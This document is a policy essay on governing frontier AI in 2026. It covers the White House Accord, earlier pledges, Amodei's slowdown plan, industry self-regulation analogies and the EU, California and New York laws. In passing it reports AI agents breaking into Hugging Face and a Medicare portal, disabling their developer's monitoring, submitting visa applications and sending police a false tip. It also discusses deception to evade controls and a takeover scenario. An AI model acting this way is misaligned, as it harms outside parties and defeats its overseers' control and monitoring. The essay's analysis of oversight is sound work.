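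In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Lawsuits and official investigations have followed the year's incidents. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, which is relevant to the argument that developers can act within days. Anthropic's policy would not have required a faster warning. It provides for briefings to directors, trustees and employees and for public risk reports every three to six months, but it does not require Anthropic to tell outsiders when a model has broken into their systems.

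## Industry-wide pledges and the White House Accord

A developer that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so a careful one has good reason to want rules that also bind its rivals. Its reputation also depends on how they behave. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced bills to rein in the whole industry, and Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

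A shared reputation means that each company can lose business through its rivals' carelessness, but it does not make the rivals careful. Suppose that an accident at any of six developers would cost the group $60 billion in lost business, split evenly among them. One developer can save $200 million by skipping a round of tests, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. This adds $600 million to the group's expected losses, but the developer that skipped the tests bears only a sixth of that, $100 million, so it expects to gain $100 million overall. All six would benefit from a rule against skipping tests, but each would gain by breaking it while the others kept it.

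A common rule must therefore do more than state what everyone already thinks is right. It must meet the tests of credible enforcement and be precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. An unenforced rule can even do harm. A careless company gains the most from signing it, because its signature looks the same as a careful company's when nobody checks.

### Pledges before the Accord

In July 2023, seven American companies promised President Biden to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that year, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

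Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that had good security but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero, so the grades show how little outsiders could confirm and probably understate what the companies did.

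The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati firms as well as American ones, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

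The Seoul pledge had some effect, since it required signatories to publish a framework by a deadline and anyone could check whether they had. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and finished it that August. But eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing that METR counted, and they suffered no penalty.

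The promise not to develop a dangerous model has proved weaker than the promise to publish. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul. The company could answer that the Seoul text lets each signatory set its own thresholds, but no one is responsible for judging whether that is a valid defense.

### The text of the Accord

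President Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (NDTV Profit, 2026) on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Representatives of Microsoft attended the White House gathering that day, but the company did not sign. No company from outside the United States signed either.

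Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes nearly the whole document. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into systems or otherwise gain unintended access.
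2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the closing passage, in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies are committed to them either way.

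Almost all of this concerns procedure. Only the clause on hacking, which plainly responds to the summer's break-ins, specifies a result that the controls should achieve. No layer requires a company to delay training or hold back a release, even if the auditor finds that its controls have failed. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the company may keep selling the model while it does so.

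NDTV Profit notes that the Accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that no federal agency supervises compliance and no government body certifies it. The auditors report to the company's directors, and nobody has to publish the reports or send them to a public authority, so outsiders would have to rely on a company such as Meta to tell them whether it had kept its commitments.

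Londono considers it an advantage that companies can choose their own auditors, because government licensing of auditors could become slow and rigid. That concern is fair, but it does not justify letting the audited company choose, since an industry body or a lottery could assign auditors without licensing.

### What "morally binding" can mean

When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to Alaska Native News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, argues that people who deliberately lead others to expect something, knowing that the others want to be sure of it, wrong them if they let them down without good reason. The signatories wrote that their controls would give customers and the public confidence, so on this account they have some moral obligation to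 the public, and the president could not release them from it on the public's behalf.

A moral obligation must still be specific enough for people to tell when a company has broken it. Whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, so if a model broke into a hospital's computers, its developer could say that the controls had been robust and the break-in was bad luck. The public could blame the company, but could not read the audit that would settle the argument.

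The law may add to the moral obligation. Londono points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break a public promise. For the Accord, this would work best against a plain falsehood, such as claiming to have an auditor that does not exist. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. It also cannot usually fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so S in the deterrence condition starts low. It normally obtains an order first and seeks fines if the company violates that order.

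Shareholders might have a stronger claim than consumers. Several signatories are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts let shareholders sue directors who ignore signs of serious trouble. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. A board committee that receives audit reports cannot later claim it did not know about the problems they describe. The committee may therefore be the Accord's most useful layer, though damages from such a suit go to the company rather than to people its model has harmed.

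### The defence and the critics

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the agreement "a significant positive step" because the leader of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. Amodei was cooler and told reporters that it was only "a start", *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Of these three defences, only Amodei's implies that something further must follow.

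The National Law Review article makes the best argument for the Accord. Banks, manufacturers and public companies routinely submit to independent audits because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. AI changes so fast that a regulator who prescribed every safeguard would soon be enforcing obsolete rules, whereas an auditor can check whether current safeguards work. All six companies have now publicly endorsed that principle, including Meta, whose chief executive opposes review before release. That makes it harder for any of them to argue later that outside scrutiny is impossible or would reveal too many secrets.

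In Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke complained of another closed-door meeting and more promises that the companies would make and break in secret. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, counts 308 words in the document and argues that every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The companies had spent September asking for binding federal rules, so by this account they signed something weaker than any of them had publicly demanded.

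The newsletter's other charge is that the codification clause would let six companies write a law they already obey, while smaller rivals and developers of open-weight models paid to catch up. Both charges can be true, but they are in tension, because four thin layers would not cost a newcomer much. A detailed law that copied the incumbents' arrangements and applied to everyone would be the danger to competition, and legislators can avoid that by exempting small firms, as California did with some of the duties in SB 53.

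It is also uncertain whether all six companies already had the four layers. In December they promised to form an internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, which suggests that not every company had done so years before.

### What followed

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as the companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This consultation does not give the religious organisations a vote.

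The task force took its first action within days. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces it to an Anthropic model that, according to a State Department spokesman, had submitted visa applications during a test. Anthropic also disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The White House then declared that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, calling this "not optional". Such a duty would fill the gap that let OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal go unreported for months. The Accord contains no such duty, so the White House was already asking for more than the companies had agreed to.

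In the Axios column *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote on 20 October that the leading companies were "creating a national self-governing structure". This is the columnists' own description of a trend, and the column names no new institution and reports no audit. Much of it concerns plans to share the industry's wealth, such as Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and Musk's promise of a SpaceX share for every American child. Such gifts do not limit AI models. On restraints, the columnists observe that everything depends on the public trusting very large companies to police themselves.

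The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business. Each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

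These deadlines are an improvement because anyone will be able to check in January whether each of the six companies has named an auditor. The meetings also give officials a regular opportunity to ask difficult questions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is one of the task force's vice-chairs. According to AI Central, his agency began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies before the Accord. As of early December, however, there is no public record of a completed audit under the Accord.

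Outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic under a separate promise that Amodei made two weeks before the signing. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also joined eight other AI companies and six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Signatories promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The shutdown promise goes beyond anything in the Accord. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the call, so it does not cover two of Anthropic's main competitors.

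### Amodei's three stages

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, is the most developed plan for common restraint from inside the industry. His two reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

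He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, which makes them worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three stages, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

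1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
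3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Stage one makes the later stages possible, since no company will honour a speed limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the call, and Musk proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November Amodei wrote that the Accord had advocated similar steps. That gives the Accord too much credit, because its auditors assess the controls a company has chosen to have, while someone who works inside the company every day may notice a problem that nobody has written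 down.

Competition law is an obstacle to democratic coordination. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel, whatever its purpose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition itself. Companies can usually agree on technical standards, but a joint limit on the pace of progress would be much riskier legally. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver.

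Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". His suspicion is reasonable, because the same agreement could make the public safer and the leading companies richer. Having a public body write the limit, or at least approve it, would help with that problem and would also make the second stage more like regulation than a pledge.

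Global coordination has the least support in the United States and China, where it matters most. Trump responded to the essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, Alberto reports. The White House did agree with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, a smaller step that Amodei welcomed.

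By November he had moved from coordination to legislation. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a limit on the pace of frontier AI development.

### What five developers want from governments

The other large developers do not all want such a law. OpenAI's public statements favour government involvement in general terms. When Trump issued a milder order on frontier models in June, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI, and that Altman told the UN Security Council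 the company would slow down. OpenAI also dropped its opposition to California's safety bills. Zuckerberg, by contrast, has argued that the labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

| Developer | What it asks for | Who would have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal law with Amodei's five elements | A public body that can block or reverse a release |
| Google | A US-led standards body, not a new federal agency | Mostly the developers, who would certify themselves to an industry-funded body |
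| Meta | Little beyond voluntary commitments | The developer |
| Microsoft | Public licences for the data centres that train frontier models | A public licensing body, at least for training |
| OpenAI | National and international standards, with the United States in the lead | Unclear, since it supports both public standards and an industry body |

The positions fit the companies' interests fairly well. Meta is trying to catch up, and a slowdown would leave it behind. Anthropic leads and would lose less from a speed limit that applied to everyone. But self-interest does not fully explain Anthropic's position, because it is also asking for an authority that could switch off its products, some months after the government did so.

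### A regulator run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own AI standards body. Hassabis proposed one on 14 July, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its founders hope to launch it by early 2027.

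The fullest account of the AI safety organization planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The organization would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and turn the labs' earlier promises into definite standards, which would supply much of what the Accord lacks. The planners have not decided whether it would test models itself or who would have to join. They do not expect it to evaluate Meta or most open-weight developers at first, although it could include them later if they build a sufficiently capable model.

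The three companies had wanted a public-private partnership. The White House drafted an order for one, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies now plan to proceed without government oversight.

That is a serious loss, because the model they have in mind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), depends on government. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers, and federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and an expelled firm generally has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals, which protects brokers from a regulator that their rivals might capture. A standards authority that companies can decline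 to join would lack FINRA's power over its members. A developer it expelled would lose some reputation but no customers, unless business clients or insurers began to insist on membership.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried common rules without penalties, and economists have measured the results. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, fearing for the industry's reputation, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and follow codes of practice for matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Companies assessed their own progress, and for years they needed no outside verification.

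Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's effect on pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox used these reports for about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each company by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that level.

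Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. After the programme began, its members improved more slowly than non-members, which was not what the association had promised. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Membership was not randomly assigned, so members may have differed from other companies in ways they could not measure.

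A later study, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. The most likely explanation is that companies followed the codes where it served their own interests, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

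If the same holds for AI, pledges should work best against harms that fall on the developer. No one has to tell a developer to fix a model that deletes the developer's own research files, but a model that helps a stranger write a convincing scam in Swahili does the developer very little harm.

The Accord improves on early Responsible Care by providing for an outside auditor from the start, and six companies can watch one another more easily than the members of a large trade association can. But a failure of the Accord would be harder to detect. King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's failure because the law forced every plant to publish comparable figures. AI developers publish no common measure of incidents per task, so nobody could repeat the study on the Accord.

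### Nuclear operators and INPO

Self-regulation has worked much better in American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a grade. INPO shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

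Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the executives' belief that another meltdown anywhere would ruin them all. Federal law also requires every reactor's owner to contribute, up to a limit, if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that reactor's own insurance. In the calculation at the start of this section, that would be like making each company pay more of the cost of the others' accidents, which gives it a strong reason to inspect the other companies.

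Emergency shutdowns fell steeply in the decade after 1980. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules in the same years. Both also failed to catch a danger in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

Rees reports that people in the industry called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet", and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what the regulator contributed. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then told the owner's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and within months the company's chairman and its president were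 leaving. Peer pressure worked on the owner once the plant was losing money every day because of a public shutdown order.

INPO's methods would suit AI in some ways. Visiting experts from rival companies would understand what they saw, and Musk's idea that labs should test one another's models is a rough version of this peer review. But most reactor owners in the 1980s were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could discuss their mistakes freely. AI developers guard their methods from each other and stand to gain when a rival has problems. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which encourages candour but leaves the public to take the results on trust.

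The larger difference is that no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. Offshore drilling is a cautionary example. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create their own version of INPO to supplement, not replace, stronger government oversight. The commission said the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, was unfit to run it, but the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute in 2011.

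## Government regulation and its penalties

The oil companies could put their safety centre inside their own lobbying group because the presidential commission that advised against it had no power to stop them. The case for state regulation starts from the fact that a legislature would have had that power. Its supporters also think a state has a better claim than a company to set limits, because most of the people AI may harm have not consented to the risk, but many of them can vote.

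### Harm to people outside the bargain

Customers who distrust a developer can switch to another, but switching could not protect Australians when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal, because the breach did not depend on whether they had used an OpenAI product. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It falls on neither the buyer nor the seller, so neither has much reason to consider it when they agree on a price.

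One remedy is to let the victims sue. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that this is sometimes not enough, because the threat of a lawsuit motivates a company only up to the amount it could pay, and only if its victims are likely to find out who harmed them. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million because it can't lose more than it owns. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million would cost less than the harm it prevented but more than it saved the company. A regulator can require the company to adopt it in advance.

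The democratic part of the argument is stronger for some regulators than for others. Californians elect their attorney general, and New York's new AI office is part of a department under an elected governor. The European Commission is less directly accountable to voters, though the European Parliament approves it and can dismiss it. None of the three is accountable to people elsewhere, such as Australians, so elections support a state's claim to protect its own citizens much better than its claim to decide for everyone else.

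Courts can also order a company to change its practices, and inspectors with legal powers do not need its permission to investigate. The Mail & Guardian article adds that governments have leverage even without new laws, since developers depend on them for energy, export permissions and public contracts, and governments could make some of these conditional on independent evaluation. This leverage works quickly, but nothing ensures that a government will use it for safety.

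### What regulators know and whom they help

Shavell's analysis also contains the best argument against regulators, which is that companies usually know more about their own risks. The European Union has had trouble with this. The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July, before all of it applied. In the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they conceded that technical standards had arrived late and that the burden on companies was heavier than they had expected.

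Legislators can reduce the problem by setting the duties in law and leaving the details to an agency. New York's RAISE Act, for example, lets the state's AI office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without new legislation. Regulators also lack some information only because nobody is required to report it, and reporting requirements can fix that. Speed is harder to improve, because even a well-informed agency must usually consult before it makes a rule, and the company can then challenge the rule in court.

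Other critics fear that rules will protect the largest companies. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Even without lobbying, fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.04% for one that takes in $50 billion. Europe's privacy law provides some evidence of this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors soon after the law took effect in 2018, and that the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated.

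The privacy law applied to small vendors too, whereas California and New York impose most of their AI duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold answers much of the objection, but a small company could also build something dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged this risk in their findings and said they might need another law for smaller developers.

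### A government that wants the limits removed

Anthropic and the government reversed their usual roles in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed the company to drop limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, but it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it permit all lawful uses by 27 February. He threatened otherwise to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the military needs, or to declare it a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

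Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, although Congress wrote the law behind it to address sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

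The government had a serious argument. Voters choose who commands the armed forces, and a contractor that can veto a lawful operation has the kind of private power that supporters of regulation object to. But this argument only justifies buying from another supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, so the military could get an alternative without punishing Anthropic.

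The dispute complicates the case for giving governments more power over models. An official who can block a release for safety reasons could also threaten to block it until the developer agrees to a military contract. Courts are one protection, and Judge Lin acted within a month. The division of power between state and federal governments also helps, since a state attorney general does not take orders from the Pentagon.

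The safety laws offer no protection here. California's and New York's laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military uses. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

California has a strong financial reason to be lenient with AI companies, which makes its decision to sue OpenAI more impressive. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

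### Three laws in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for the most capable | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| **Main duties** | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it, reduce serious risks and secure it | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report on internal use | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
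| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
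| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's deadline is vaguer than the others because the AI Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Companies that sign the code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against general-purpose models since 2 August. Models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land, but the exemption now mostly covers old models.

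The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedural rules, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing, which matters because a company that could watch the test could prepare for it. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

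In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it initially finds that the developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage. Neither of the two American state laws gives officials a comparable power. A developer might challenge the Commission's power in court. The Commission adopted these rules under articles of the Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and fines, and a court could decide that stopping a release goes beyond those details.

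Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), a copy of the Act's text, states that the Commission "may request" a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The July amendment also gave the AI Office sole authority over most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these products, its officials can enter and seal business premises only within the Union, so they can't do so in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research.

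SB 53 regulates documents more strictly than accidents. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. In those three, a stolen or uncontrolled model has caused death or injury, or a catastrophic risk (a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) has materialised. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

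OpenAI could argue that SB 53 never required it to report the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody and is not known to have caused damage on that scale. The incident OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents switched off the company's own monitoring, fits the fourth form better. California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a State Assembly analysis, amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

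SB 53 also punishes a developer for breaking its own safety framework. This rewards vague drafting, because a developer that makes precise promises has a harder time defending itself. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model rated high risk for hacking, without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported.

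The RAISE Act copies California's definitions, including the narrow one for incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill the legislature originally passed was much tougher. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have required an annual independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

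The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, however, adds a new requirement. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

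### The penalties against $50 billion in revenue

Consider a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, which comes to about $95,000 a minute.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 10½ minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 10½ minutes |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
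| EU AI Act, one fine | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,500 violations to match one maximum EU fine, and New York 501. California's law, SB 53, does not define how to count violations, so a developer that ignores its framework for a month might have committed one or thirty.

The EU's percentage applies to worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, so a company cannot reduce the fine by selling little in Europe. Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, interprets the Act's fines as based on the turnover of the whole corporate group. A fine on Google could then exceed $12 billion, because it would depend on the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which passed $400 billion in 2025. Using the previous year's turnover benefits a fast-growing company, which may be earning twice as much by the time it is fined.

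The European Commission's *Article 101* sets no limit on the number of fines. A developer can be fined for breaking the Act, giving misleading information, ignoring a request for corrective measures, or refusing access to a model. EU law's general principle against double punishment rules out a second fine for the same conduct, but a developer that continues the conduct after the first decision commits a new breach. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day of noncompliance, but gives no rate for them. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts when the breach ends.

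The fine does not require intent, because negligence is enough, so a developer can also incur one for a careless test.

Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets the developer release a model a month early and raises that month's revenue by 5%, or $208 million. Either state's penalty for a single violation would be far too small to deter the developer, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if it thought it had at least a 14% chance of being caught and fined.

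But regulators seldom impose the maximum. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, about 1.5% of the maximum, which is 10% of worldwide turnover. The same fraction of $1.5 billion is $22 million, and a developer that stood to gain $208 million would break the rule even if it were certain to be fined. An order to withdraw a model would cost the developer much more. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, it would lose $27 million a day, which would wipe out the gain in about eight days.

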